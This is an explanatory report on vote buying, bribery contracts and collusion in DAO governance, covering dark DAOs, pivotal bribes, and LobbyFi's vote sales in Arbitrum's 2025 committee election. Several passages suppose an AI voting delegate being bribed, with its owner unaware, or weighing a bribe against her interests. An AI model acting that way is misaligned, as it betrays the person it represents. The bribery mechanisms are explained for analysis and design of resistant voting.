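# Vote buying, bribery markets and collusion among AI voting delegates

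## Why votes are hard to buy in secret ballots and easy to buy on blockchains

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain and changes both by a vote of its members. A blockchain is a shared ledger, kept on many computers, that anyone can read and no single party can rewrite. Well-known DAOs govern financial services such as the exchange Uniswap and the lender Compound, where members vote on interest rates, software upgrades and grants. Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, put the combined treasuries of all DAOs at more than $22 billion in August 2024. Sums that large give people a reason to pay for control over them. Vote buying in a DAO means paying a member for their vote, or paying the delegate who votes on the member's behalf, who may now be an AI agent.

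### How a DAO votes

A DAO runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. They execute as written and can hold and pay out money. Two strangers can do business through a smart contract without trusting each other, because it keeps the money until its conditions are met.

Most DAOs use token-weighted voting, in which a member's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they hold or have received by delegation. Each member acts through an address, which works like a public account number, and controls it with a private key, a long secret number. The key produces digital signatures, which let anyone verify, without seeing the key, that someone who has it approved an exact message. A signature doesn't identify who used the key, so anyone with a copy can vote as the member.

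Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 DAOs with large treasuries and found that 24 vote on-chain and 24 use Snapshot, a platform that collects signed messages outside the blockchain for free. In an on-chain vote, the member sends the vote to the DAO's contract as a transaction and pays a fee. The contract adds up the weights, and if the proposal passes, anyone can trigger the change. Snapshot weighs each vote by the tokens at the voter's address, and a trusted group of people then carries out the result, though they can refuse. A briber who wins a Snapshot vote therefore still needs that group to act, while one who wins an on-chain vote can trigger the change directly unless the DAO has given somebody a veto.

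Under both methods, votes are mostly public. In 47 of the 48 DAOs, anyone could see each vote as soon as the member cast it. The exception, Illuvium, encrypted votes during the voting period and published them all afterwards. Snapshot's default page displays the proposer's identity, every individual vote and a running total (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026, *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance*).

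Members who do not want to follow every proposal can delegate. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same 48 DAOs, defines delegation as transferring the voting right without the money right. The owner keeps the tokens, can sell them, and can take the voting power back at any time. The person or program that receives the voting power is a delegate. Delegates seem to be gaining influence. According to DL News' *DAOs grew quieter and more concentrated in 2025*, the number of voters fell that year in several major DAOs, while the number of votes cast rose in all six that the underlying report covered. The report attributes this pattern to professional delegates and other large holders.

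### Three obstacles, and what becomes of them

Political vote buying has a long history, but it rarely works like an ordinary market. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a blog post that prompted much of the later research, gives three reasons: vote buying is usually a crime, the secret ballot stops the buyer from checking how the seller voted, and the seller has no guarantee that the buyer will pay.

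Blockchains weaken the criminal law's deterrent to vote buying but don't remove it. Under the US federal statute (GovInfo), both the buyer and the seller of a vote face a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both. The statute covers only elections for public office, so it doesn't apply to a vote on Compound's interest rates. *Perils of current DAO governance* (Manzano Kharman and Smyth, 2024) describes vote buying in DAOs as legal. That is probably too broad, since a delegate who takes money to vote against the people he represents may be liable under other laws. Enforcement is also difficult because the buyer and seller may know each other only by their blockchain addresses and live in different countries.

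Political elections once lacked secrecy too. Americans used to vote by voice, by show of hands or by standing on one side of the town common, where an employer or landlord could watch. Manzano Kharman and Smyth date the first successful use of identical ballots and a private booth to Australia in 1856. The booth makes a bribe a poor investment because a voter can accept it and then secretly vote as she likes. DAOs have, in effect, returned to public voting. Pseudonymous addresses hide voters' names to some degree, but a briber needs to see only that a given address, with a given number of tokens, voted yes.

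Smart contracts can prevent a vote buyer from withholding payment. In Hacking Distributed's simplest example, token holders deposit their tokens in a contract, which votes yes with all of them, holds them until the vote has closed, and then returns them along with the bribe. Because the contract casts the votes and already holds the bribe money, token holders cannot take the bribe and vote no, and the briber cannot refuse to pay.

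Once delivery and payment are both secure, only the price remains to be settled, and small holders will sell for little. Suppose a harmful proposal would cost a holder $500, and her vote has one chance in 10,000 of being pivotal, meaning that it decides the result. Selling her vote then costs her 5 cents on average, so an offer of 10 cents leaves her better off. If 10,000 holders reason this way, the briber spends $1,000 and the holders together lose $5 million. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two sums is why vote buying worries people who design voting systems. A large holder, who may well be pivotal and has more to lose, will ask for much more.

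Low turnout helps the briber further, since he needs less voting power to win. Fábrega and colleagues describe a vote in which half of all tokens stay idle and ordinary voters favour a proposal by two to one. Large holders with just 12.6% of all tokens can defeat it. Ordinary voters cast the other 37.4%, with roughly 24.9% for and 12.5% against, so the large holders bring the total against to 25.1%. Half is a generous assumption for most DAOs. In the 36 DAOs that make holders register before they vote, Pahari and colleagues found that holders had registered only 21% of outstanding tokens on average by September 2025, and turnout cannot exceed that figure.

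An attacker can also buy tokens instead of bribing voters. In July 2024 a group gathered more than 680,000 Compound tokens, some of them borrowed, and pushed through a proposal that many in Compound's forum strongly opposed. Pahari and colleagues found that more than four-fifths of the votes in favour arrived in a burst that began 34 minutes before the close, and that the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. But tokens are expensive, and the buyer loses money if the attack drives their price down. If the attacker buys only the votes, the seller still holds the tokens and bears that loss.

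Everyone can read a bribery contract on a public blockchain, so opponents can count the purchased votes and organise against them. A briber can get round this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner and runs code that the owner cannot alter. Through remote attestation, someone far away can check which code a TEE is running. If Bob wants to check Alice's machine, her processor computes a fingerprint of the program in its TEE and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Bob then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program he expects.

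A trusted execution environment (TEE) can be used to show a film distributor that a customer's player will not copy the film, or to show a vote buyer that a seller's wallet will vote as he wishes. The wallet holds the seller's private key in the TEE, lets her spend her money as usual, and refuses to sign any vote except the one the buyer ordered. Her key is then "encumbered", meaning that she owns it but can use it only within fixed rules. No contract need appear on the blockchain, and outsiders see an ordinary vote. Hacking Distributed gave the name "dark DAO" to a hidden organisation, run by software, that buys votes this way. A flaw in the processor, or a manufacturer willing to help one side, would break the guarantee.

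### Ballot secrecy, receipt-freeness and coercion resistance

DAOs could try to make votes harder to buy by hiding them. How well this works depends on what the system hides and from whom. Cryptographers distinguish three properties that people usually group together under the term "secret ballot". Suppose Maria holds 100 tokens and wants to vote no, and Victor offers her $20 to vote yes.

Ballot secrecy means that others cannot see how a person voted. Maria's computer encrypts her vote, so Victor, who wants to buy it, sees only a meaningless string. But the encryption mixes in a random number, which her computer knows. Maria can therefore cast a yes and send Victor the number as a receipt. He encrypts a yes with the same number, sees that the result matches the string she published, and pays her. Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, found this defect in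 all the earlier verifiable secret-ballot protocols and observed that it brought back the vote buying that the voting booth had made impractical.

Receipt-freeness prevents this by making it impossible for a voter to prove how she voted, even if she wants to. Maria can still tell Victor that she voted yes, but she could show him the same evidence if she had voted no. So she can take the $20 and vote no. Victor can work this out, so he has little reason to offer the money.

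*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2013) describes three attacks that succeed against receipt-free systems, none of which requires Victor to have proof of how Maria voted. He can buy her private key before the vote and cast the ballot himself. He can pay her to stay at home and then check the list of people who voted. Or he can have her submit a random ballot, which doesn't help him in a single case but weakens the other side if he does it across a district full of its supporters.

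Coercion resistance is the stronger property that covers such cases, in which the voter can deceive a briber or coercer who gives orders or demands keys before or during the vote. Delaune, Kremer and Ryan (2006), in *Coercion-Resistance and Receipt-Freeness in Electronic Voting*, likewise have the voter cooperate interactively with the coercer. In the scheme of Juels and colleagues, Maria receives a secret voting credential when she registers. When Victor asks for it, she sells him a fake one, which he uses to vote yes. The authorities counting the votes compare credentials in encrypted form and discard his ballot without his being able to tell. Later Maria votes no with the real credential. For the scheme to work, Maria must be able to register without Victor's interference. She must also reach the ballot box at some point over an anonymous channel, because if Victor could see who took part,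 he could still pay people to abstain.

Manzano Kharman and Smyth reviewed the main voting tools that DAOs used and found none that gave lasting ballot secrecy. Part of the difficulty is that DAO members generate their own keys on their own machines, and no registrar issues credentials in a setting that everyone trusts. Hacking Distributed concluded that any such system is open to vote buying. A member might create her key inside a briber's TEE, which would leave her no copy outside it that she could use to break the deal.

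The same tools also threaten systems outside the blockchain world. *Expanding the Toolbox*, by Finogina, Herranz and Rønne, describes an attack on a method that lets voters test whether their device encrypts votes correctly. The device commits to an encrypted ballot, and the voter then chooses to cast it or audit it. If she audits, the device reveals the random number used in the encryption and she starts again. She never learns the number for the ballot she casts, so she should have no receipt. The attack works by making that choice for her. Suppose Victor wants Maria to vote yes. He tells her to encrypt a yes, post the encrypted ballot to Bitcoin and wait for the next block, whose contents nobody can predict. If the block begins with a 0, she must audit and publish the random number. If it begins with a 1, she must cast. If she secretly encrypts a no, she has a one-in-two chance of having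 to reveal it. Victor can raise the chance of catching her to any level *p* by requiring audits more often, but each vote then takes 1/(1 − *p*) attempts on average, or ten for a 90% chance. A willing seller can use the same procedure to make herself a receipt.

### Bribery, renting, collusion and correlated voting

Votes can line up for different reasons, whether or not they are secret. It is bribery only when someone pays for a particular choice. Victor's $20 is a bribe because he pays it only for a yes.

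A holder who rents out voting power is paid for letting someone else decide how to vote, whatever they choose. Something close to this happens on a large scale at Curve, a DAO that gives the most votes and the largest share of profits to members who lock their tokens away for four years. Many members instead pass their tokens to an intermediary, Convex, which locks them and gives the members a tradeable substitute plus most of the profits. Convex gets the votes, and by Pahari and colleagues' count it held 53% of the voting power in Curve. The members gave up their votes for income and the freedom to sell, without anyone having to bribe them to vote a particular way.

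Voters collude when they agree, explicitly or tacitly, to act together against the people they represent or against the other voters. Three delegates who promise to back one another's grant applications regardless of merit are colluding, even if no money changes hands.

In correlated voting, votes coincide without any agreement because voters read the same information, follow the same instructions or, if they are software, run on the same model. Fábrega and colleagues cite interviews in which DAO members admitted to voting with influential figures to protect their own reputations. This habit may be common. Across 127,281 Snapshot proposals, Balietti and colleagues found that an option the proposer had voted for received a share of voting power 58.8 percentage points higher than a comparable option. About a third of that difference came from the proposer's own tokens and the rest from other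 voters, who may have deferred to the proposer or just agreed.

The voting record alone often cannot show whether voters are a cartel or just like-minded, because both groups vote the same way. Manzano Kharman and Smyth report on an analysis of Dash, a DAO in which 4,987 voting computers had taken part in 577 decisions. Small, dense clusters of these computers voted identically every time. Some also had nearly identical network details, which is evidence from outside the voting record and suggests that a single owner controlled several voters.

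### Why DAOs want AI delegates

An AI delegate is an AI agent that advises on votes or casts them, for one person or for a group. The case for using one starts with low turnout, which is typically only about 5% of circulating tokens, according to *Concave is the New Linear* (2026). *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (Beccuti and Schneider, 2026) points to the effort of evaluating proposals, which often takes technical and economic judgement, and to the small chance that one holder's vote will change the outcome. Human delegates can read the proposals for holders, but somebody then has to reward them for doing it properly. An AI agent could read every proposal cheaply and vote according to its owner's stated preferences. Members of Arbitrum, a large DAO that governs a network built on Ethereum, have proposed personal voting agents like this, according to *DAO-AI* (2025). *Toward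 Web 4.0* (2026) suggests that agents could raise participation, but warns that a few sophisticated ones could come to dominate.

A token holder who ignores her DAO is inconvenient to bribe, because the briber has to find her, make an offer and get her to act. Once she has an AI agent that votes every time, the briber can try to reach the agent or the company that runs it, and she may never hear of the offer. His chances of success depend on who can pay, who can check that the vote went as ordered, and who can see the deal.

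## The CarbonVote contract of 2018: a public contract that buys votes

In July 2018 Philip Daian, Tyler Kell, Ian Miers and Ari Juels, researchers at Cornell University, published a working smart contract that buys votes, along with the Hacking Distributed post that introduced the dark DAO. They aimed the contract at CarbonVote, a poll of people who hold Ether, Ethereum's currency, that weights each account's vote by its balance.

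CarbonVote had already helped to settle a large dispute. In 2016 a thief drained The DAO, an early DAO on Ethereum, and users had to decide whether to change the blockchain so that The DAO's members could get their money back. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *To fork or not to fork* (2016), the CarbonVote poll would set the default choice in Geth, a program for running Ethereum. That vote was over by 2018, so the contract was a demonstration, but Ethereum's users were still running similar polls.

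### Following the money

In CarbonVote, a holder votes yes by sending a transaction to one address and no by sending it to another. Her Ether stays in her account, and she can change her vote until the poll closes because a later vote replaces an earlier one. This lets a seller cheat a vote buyer. Maria could vote yes in the morning, show Victor the public record, collect her money and vote no in the afternoon. The Cornell contract prevents this by taking custody of her Ether. It can then vote with that Ether because CarbonVote accepts votes from contracts as well as from people.

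Suppose Victor wants yes to win, so he puts 50 Ether into the contract's bribe fund, the BRIBEPOOL, and offers 1 Ether for every 100 that a holder deposits. Maria deposits 100 Ether. The contract issues her 100 VOTECOIN, tokens that give her a claim on the deposit, and pays her 1 Ether from the BRIBEPOOL. At the end of the poll, the contract automatically votes yes with all the Ether deposited in it. Maria then exchanges her VOTECOIN for her 100 Ether, so she finishes with 101. Other people who want yes to win can add to the BRIBEPOOL without knowing or trusting Victor.

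As in the simpler deposit contract, neither side has to trust the other. Victor can pay Maria in advance, because she can't take her Ether back until the poll has closed. Both still rely on Ethereum, as they do whenever they hold Ether, and on the code having no bugs.

Maria loses the use of her 100 Ether while the poll runs, but if she needs the money sooner, she can sell her VOTECOIN. Someone who has no interest in the poll and doesn't mind waiting might pay 99.8 Ether for a claim on 100. Maria then has her money and is 0.8 Ether ahead, while the deposit stays in the contract and still counts as a yes vote. So the bribe only has to cover the discount that the most patient buyer she can find would accept, even if Maria herself would want more for waiting.

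A briber can also leave the tokens with their owner. CarbonVote published a full log of who had voted which way, so a contract could pay every address that voted yes in the final count. The contract would need an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to smart contracts, and both parties would also have to trust the oracle. This version is more relevant to delegates, human or AI. They typically have no tokens to deposit, because the owners keep them, but they can vote as ordered and collect the bribe once the public record confirms the vote.

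### Why a small holder sells for little

A bribe of 1% may be far more than Victor needs to pay, because a small holder loses so little on average by selling. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, makes this argument in *Votes as buy orders* with an example in which each of 1,000 voters has a 1% chance of deciding the result. One reply points out that this chance depends on how close the voter expects the result to be. A briber can lower that chance by buying more votes than he needs, since a member who expects the proposal to pass comfortably has little reason to turn money down. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) works out the cheapest set of bribes that is certain to pass a proposal when each member privately knows how much they would dislike the result. If members vote simultaneously, the buyer has to bribe at least 50% more members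 than the number of votes required.

Most DAO votes aren't close. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026), in *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights*, studied about 238,000 votes on 39 financial platforms and found that the winning side typically had nearly all the votes. A small holder is therefore usually right to think that her vote won't matter. But on average, about four voters together cast half of the voting power used on a proposal, and holders of that size can often swing a result.

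### The pivotal bribe

A voter wants compensation for even a small chance that her vote will decide the result. The briber can avoid most of this cost by promising to compensate her fully only if her vote turns out to be pivotal, and by making the same promise to so many voters that no single vote is pivotal.

Take 101 people with one vote each, who each gain $10 if yes wins and lose $10 if no wins. Victor now wants no to win. He promises $0.01 to everyone who votes no, plus $20 if that vote proves pivotal. A no vote is pivotal when exactly 51 people vote no, since any one of them could have reversed the result. Maria's payoff depends on what the other 100 voters do:

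| Others who vote no | Maria votes yes | Maria votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or fewer | Yes wins: +$10.00 | Yes wins: $10 + $0.01 = +$10.01 |
| Exactly 50 | Yes wins: +$10.00 | No wins: −$10 + $0.01 + $20 = +$10.01 |
| 51 or more | No wins: −$10.00 | No wins: −$10 + $0.01 = −$9.99 |

Voting no leaves her a cent better off in every row, so she doesn't have to guess how the others will vote. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. If all 101 voters reason as she does, they all vote no, nobody is pivotal, and Victor pays 101 × $0.01 = $1.01. The result costs the voters a total of $2,020 compared with a win for yes.

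The $20 covers the whole difference to Maria between winning and losing. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) use the same figure in *DAO Decentralization*, where they assume that flipping a vote costs slightly more than twice the voter's stake. With a pivotal bribe, Victor has to promise that price but normally doesn't have to pay it.

His worst case is exactly 51 no votes, because all 51 are then pivotal and he owes 51 × $20.01 = $1,020.51. He must have this money and convince the voters that he has it. He can convince them by locking it in a smart contract that later returns whatever it hasn't paid out.

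*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) proves that a briber who can only offer a fixed sum for each vote must fully compensate a bare majority of voters to be sure of winning. Here that would take 51 × $20 = $1,020. Victor needs about the same amount, but he gets almost all of it back.

Dal Bó also found that the briber only has to approach one more person than a bare majority, so Victor could make his offer to 52 people and pay $0.52. The method works under any majority rule short of unanimity. If a decision needs everyone's consent, every vote for it is pivotal and Victor has to pay in full. He also has to pay in full if a single holder has more than half the tokens, because that holder's vote is always pivotal.

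Blockchain developers often know this idea as the "P + epsilon" attack. The name comes from a closely related scheme that Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, credits to Andrew Miller. It targets systems like SchellingCoin, where people vote on whether something is true and everyone who votes with the majority earns a reward, P. An attacker who wants the false answer to win promises each person who votes for it P plus a small extra sum, epsilon, to be paid only if that answer loses. Voters who expect the false answer to lose can earn more by voting for it and taking the bribe, while those who expect it to win should vote for it anyway to earn the reward. Everyone therefore votes for the false answer, it wins, and the attacker owes nothing. Voters in that scheme care only about the reward, but DAO members also have a stake in the decision, so Dal Bó's version fits them better.

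### Altruists, rival bribers and doubters

The table assumes that Maria cares only about her own money. Suppose instead that she cares as much about everyone else's. If exactly 50 others vote no, her no vote decides the result, and the 50 people who voted yes lose $20 each without compensation. If exactly 51 others vote no, hers is the 52nd no vote, so nobody is pivotal any longer and those 51 people lose their $20 payments. In both cases, voting no gains her a cent and costs other people about $1,000. She should refuse unless she thinks the chance of either case is below roughly one in 100,000. But if she is sure that everyone else will accept, her refusal helps nobody.

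A voter who dislikes the act of voting no is harder to buy, because she dislikes it however the others vote. She may feel it is wrong, or she may be a delegate who has to justify her record. Dal Bó calculates this case for three voters. By the same reasoning, if each of the 101 voters would give up $1 to avoid voting no, Victor must pay $1.01 to each of 52 voters, or $52.52 in total. That is a hundred times the earlier total, but still small compared with the damage.

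Somebody who wants yes to win could offer a counter-bribe. An offer of 2 cents for every yes vote makes yes the better choice in all three rows, until Victor raises his offer to 3 cents. Raising money is harder for the defenders, since each voter would rather somebody else paid. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) found that competing lobbies bought more votes than a bare majority, as theory predicts. The extra votes make it more expensive for a rival to buy the result back.

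Voters might also agree to resist. Ideally, 50 of them would take Victor's cent while the other 51 voted yes and won. But each of the 51 could gain a cent by switching, so a promise alone wouldn't stop them. A binding pact can work, according to Dal Bó. If members agree beforehand that anyone who votes for the briber must pay those who don't, the briber has to cover that penalty too. A smart contract can enforce such a pact as easily as it enforces a bribe, if the voters organise before Victor does.

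Doubt about payment protects a vote only when the result looks close. If Maria trusts Victor to pay the cent but not the $20, she risks losing $20 if her vote is pivotal. She still gains on average by accepting if she thinks the chance of that is below one in 2,000.

Real people have been harder to bribe than the theory suggests. Kleros is an online court that draws jurors at random from its token holders and rewards those who vote with the majority. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* describes a pilot in which jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed "doge", a dog from an internet joke. Some submitters promised jurors a share of their winnings, without any guarantee of payment, and won few votes. Attackers who submitted cats then offered P + epsilon bribes guaranteed by smart contracts, but won only about 33 of 163 votes. In one dispute the bribed side won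 the first two rounds, but a community member appealed, and the cat lost the third round 14–0 when no bribe was offered.

Kleros suggests that uptake was low because the jurors may have wanted the project to succeed, found the bribe too much trouble to understand, or suspected a trapdoor in the attacker's code. Several jurors also said the sums were too small. Most jurors who voted more than once on these cases either always took the bribe or never did, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of votes. An AI delegate might not share all of the jurors' reasons. If it can easily analyse the offer and check the code, complexity offers little protection, and its owner has to rely on how it weighs the bribe against her interests.

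### What everyone can see

Anyone can look up how many VOTECOIN exist, and each one stands for an Ether that will vote yes. If there are 5,000, opponents know how many extra votes they need. They can campaign, offer bribes of their own, or ask the operators who assemble Ethereum's blocks to exclude the contract's transactions. In a poll like CarbonVote, the developers could also decline to act on the result. In CoinDesk's *The 'Dark DAO' Threat*, Daian said the remedies were mainly social and in many cases imperfect.

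All of these responses take time. a16z crypto's *DAO governance attacks, and how to avoid them* describes an attack on another DAO, Beanstalk, that finished within a single block, before anyone could react. A vote buyer could likewise wait until shortly before voting closes to make his offer.

Public votes also help the briber, who needs to know which votes were pivotal before he can pay for them. Dal Bó shows that if voters can keep their votes secret and only the winner is announced, the briber must again compensate a majority, which costs slightly more than $1,020 in the example. Publishing the number of votes on each side weakens this protection. In a committee of more than three, an elaborate public offer tied to the count could in theory reduce the cost to almost nothing again, but only if voters analyse the offer very carefully.

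Later contracts still expose the briber. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents three that bribe validators, the operators who keep Ethereum's ledger consistent, and all three leave the participants and amounts public. Hacking Distributed outlines a more private arrangement that needs no special hardware. Maria and Victor use cryptography to create a shared key that neither can sign with alone. They first sign two transactions, a yes vote and a payment that releases her money after the poll, and then she moves her Ether to the account the key controls. In the simplest version, though, she can't spend that Ether during the poll without Victor's help. Daian and his colleagues were more worried about trusted hardware, which would let her keep using her money while a hidden cartel controlled her vote.

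## LobbyFi and Arbitrum: votes for sale in real elections

The CarbonVote contract was a demonstration, but DAO members have since sold votes for real money, mostly in the open. Vote selling is routine at Curve and similar exchanges. It set off a long argument at Arbitrum, where buyers have tried to influence elections to powerful posts.

### Paid votes at Curve

Curve keeps issuing new CRV tokens to people who deposit money in its trading pools, and its members vote on how to divide the tokens among the pools. A pool that gets more CRV attracts more deposits, which makes the tokens in it easier to trade, so a project with its own token has good reason to pay for votes. If it pays voters $100,000 and their votes direct $120,000 of new CRV to its pool, it gets the subsidy for $20,000 less than it is worth.

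Platforms such as Votium and Hidden Hand handle the payments. According to Chainscore Labs, the project deposits money in a smart contract, voters review the offers and vote, and the contract divides the money among those who voted as asked. Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, report that by spring 2025 Hidden Hand had handled more than $35 million in bribes and served 19 partner projects. It charges 4% of what voters collect. Voters who don't want to compare offers can delegate their votes to Hidden Hand, which casts them wherever they earn most.

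Users of these markets openly call the payments bribes. They can accept the practice partly because the vote only divides a subsidy among projects that all want it, and the money goes to the members who own the votes. One Arbitrum delegate argues in *DAO Discussion*, a forum thread from April 2025, that people will always rent out tokens with this kind of voting power and that DAOs shouldn't fight it. The drawback, according to Colebrander and Nave, is that rich projects outbid small ones and voters follow the payment whatever they think of the pool.

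Bribes have also decided an ordinary proposal. In April 2022 a thief took $80 million from lending pools run by Tribe DAO. Its members first voted to repay the victims, then narrowly reversed that decision. Two of the victims, Olympus DAO and Frax Finance, which had lost about $21 million in total, publicly offered Tribe's members about $0.10 per token, more than $9 million in all, to vote for repayment. In September the DAO voted to repay everyone. Colebrander and Nave present this as a possible case of vote buying for a good cause, since the bribers were asking the DAO to keep its word, though the bribers also stood to get back more than twice what they offered.

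### How LobbyFi sells votes

LobbyFi sells votes on general proposals and in elections. Token holders delegate their voting power to it, and it offers the pooled votes for sale as a single bloc on each proposal it lists. It votes as the buyer chooses and pays the holders from the proceeds.

A buyer can buy the bloc immediately for a fixed price in Ether. Otherwise, LobbyFi holds an auction in which people contribute money to the option they favour, and the option with the most money gets all the votes. The winning option must raise a minimum amount, usually a tenth of the fixed price. If no option reaches the minimum, LobbyFi abstains, which still counts towards the quorum, the turnout a proposal needs to be valid. Supporters of a losing option can take their money back.

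LobbyFi's staff choose which proposals to list and what to charge. They told Colebrander and Nave that they usually ask for 1% of the expected gain when a proposal has an obvious beneficiary. They also said they keep proposals they consider harmful off the market and vote against them. This policy protects the DAO only as long as the staff judge well and stay honest.

LobbyFi had few Arbitrum votes to sell until early 2025, when one holder delegated to it about 18.9 million ARB, Arbitrum's voting token. LobbyFi's share of the votes cast rose from around 1% to more than 10%, which made it one of the DAO's largest delegates. According to a delegate in *DAO Discussion*, that holder's wallet supplied 98% of the ARB delegated to LobbyFi; Colebrander and Nave say more than 92%.

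Prices for the enlarged bloc ranged from 0.45 ETH (about $1,000) for a vote on a security audit programme to 18.85 ETH for a vote on changes to the network's fees. Even the highest price was about 0.5% of the tokens' value. Few people bought. Colebrander and Nave calculate that selling every eligible vote at the fixed price would have earned 81 ETH in the first quarter of 2025, but fixed-price sales came to only 5.202 ETH. Someone also bought about 20 million votes on a treasury proposal for 0.0652 ETH, or roughly $130. The fixed price had been 0.65 ETH, so the buyer appears to have won an auction at the minimum bid.

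Arbitrum fixes each address's voting power when a vote opens, so tokens that someone buys or borrows later don't count, but LobbyFi already has its votes by then and can sell control of them while voting is under way. One delegate complained that this lets LobbyFi's customers gain voting power during a vote, which nobody else can do under the rules.

Event Horizon, a smaller service with about 7 million ARB, pays holders to delegate their votes. The owners of some 200 voting passes then decide by majority how to cast the whole bloc. Each pass comes with an AI agent that can explain proposals or vote on the owner's behalf. Each owner has more control when fewer take part, so a briber who could influence a handful of active agents might direct all 7 million votes. Selling the bloc is also technically possible, though Colebrander and Nave say it isn't a core feature.

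### The committee election of April 2025

In a vote held from 27 March to 3 April 2025, Arbitrum elected three of twelve candidates to a new committee that would oversee OpCo, a company set up to carry out the DAO's decisions. The committee approves budgets and senior hires.

LobbyFi explained its price in *OpCo*, a forum post about the election. A member would earn $7,500 a month for a year, about 47 ETH, plus a bonus of 100,000 ARB, worth nearly 19 ETH. LobbyFi put the total at about 66 ETH and asked 5 ETH for the bloc, with auction bids starting at 0.5 ETH. It considered the sale safe because the Arbitrum Foundation, an organisation that supports the DAO, had already checked the candidates. But those checks covered matters such as identity and conflicts of interest, and it was up to the voters to judge whether a candidate would be any good.

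A buyer using the name hitmonlee.eth paid the 5 ETH, about $10,000, and received 19.3 million votes. The tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million, so the buyer paid about 0.15% of their value, or 52 cents per thousand votes. This purchase seems to account for nearly all of LobbyFi's fixed-price sales that quarter. For a candidate interested only in money, 5 ETH would be worth paying if it raised the chance of winning a 66 ETH seat by about eight percentage points. The required increase would be higher after accounting for the year of work the seat involves.

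The votes went to Joseph Schiarizzi, who said he hadn't asked for them. The table shows the six leading candidates in the official tally from Arbitrum DAO's *OpCo*, with and without the bought votes.

| Candidate | Votes, millions of ARB | Without the bought votes |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick McCorry (elected) | 54.59 | 54.59 |
| A.J. Warner (elected) | 50.21 | 50.21 |
| Frisson (elected) | 40.74 | 40.74 |
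| Joseph Schiarizzi | 26.31 | 7.01 |
| Pedro Breuer | 12.30 | 12.30 |
| Marc Zeller | 7.41 | 7.41 |

The purchase lifted Schiarizzi from sixth place to fourth, still 14.4 million votes short of a seat. With five elected seats on the committee, $10,000 would have bought one of them. Subtracting the bought votes gives only an approximate picture of the sale's effect, because the sale also changed how other people voted. One delegate said in *DAO Discussion* that many delegates deliberately moved their support to other candidates once the sale became known. Schiarizzi thought that his openness about the votes had hurt him badly.

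His experience suggests that someone could also use a vote market to damage a candidate, by buying votes for them and letting the news get out. A rule that disqualified anyone who received bought votes would make this tactic more effective.

### What the encrypted ballot hid

Arbitrum encrypts votes in its committee elections while voting is open. It publishes every vote after voting closes, as Arbitrum DAO's *Updating the Code of Conduct & DAO's Procedures* explains. During the election, anyone could see on the blockchain that hitmonlee.eth had paid for votes for option 8, Schiarizzi, but only LobbyFi knew whether it had cast them that way. Schiarizzi said he had no way to check and had only the buyer's word.

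The buyer paid first and had to trust LobbyFi until voting closed. LobbyFi had promised to publish how it used its votes, and a false report would have been discovered within days. After the election, the Foundation could state that all the votes had gone to Schiarizzi.

Temporary encryption therefore doesn't stop a patient briber, who can hold back the payment until the votes become public. Preventing that requires receipt-freeness, which the voting system MACI aims to provide. Encryption did keep the running total secret, so neither the buyer nor the delegates trying to stop Schiarizzi could tell how many votes he needed.

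Secret ballots may also have encouraged people to vote later. Entropy, a firm that helps run Arbitrum's governance, found that voters cast 50.5% of voting power in the last 24 hours of encrypted elections, compared with 41.6% in public ones. It wasn't sure that encryption was the cause, since the voting schedule had changed too. Late voting leaves more delegates free to respond to a sale if they hear of it in time.

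### Should Arbitrum ban the sales?

The Arbitrum Foundation opened *DAO Discussion* after the election, having waited so as not to harm Schiarizzi's chances. It mainly objected that members of a committee meant to represent the DAO might have won their seats through someone's money. It also warned that a vote-selling service has every incentive to gather as many votes as it can and sell them to the highest bidder, and might one day have enough to pass or defeat any proposal. The Foundation argued that staying silent would encourage vote selling.

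The Arbitrum Foundation suggested leaving bought votes out of Snapshot tallies and routing payouts through a trusted group that could return the money if votes were later disqualified. Technical upgrades would be harder to protect, because only Arbitrum's Security Council could stop one, and it would have to act during an eight-day delay. The Foundation said it would prefer to discourage vote buying and penalise it where the evidence was indisputable, but left the decision to the DAO.

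Most of the delegates who replied opposed a ban. They expected it to drive sales into private messages, where a buyer could pay a delegate $10,000 without anyone knowing. They had been able to respond to LobbyFi's sale because it was public. Some added that Arbitrum already lets people buy influence by buying tokens, so renting them is hardly a new principle. One pointed out that LobbyFi pays the token owners, while a delegate who takes a private bribe keeps the money. Likewise, an owner who tells her AI delegate to sell her vote gets paid, but she may get nothing if the company running it takes the bribe.

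One delegate also complained that the Foundation's position wasn't neutral, writing that a referee shouldn't have a favourite team. *OpCo*, in which the delegate group DAOplomats explains its vote, lists McCorry, who came first, as working for the Foundation. Warner worked for Offchain Labs, a company closely involved in Arbitrum, and Frisson for Tally, which provides voting software. Some opponents of a ban still shared the Foundation's worry. Lampros DAO, another delegate group, valued LobbyFi's openness but feared that people would trust the DAO less if important posts looked bought.

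The case against a ban depends on how easily the same votes could be sold privately. Nearly all of LobbyFi's votes came from one wallet, so a determined buyer would have needed only one deal. But that buyer would have had to find the wallet's owner, agree on a price and trust a stranger, and LobbyFi removed those obstacles for 5 ETH. A ban would probably have deterred casual buyers more than serious ones. Colebrander and Nave found no confirmed bribes at Arbitrum outside the platform, though a well-hidden bribe would be hard to detect.

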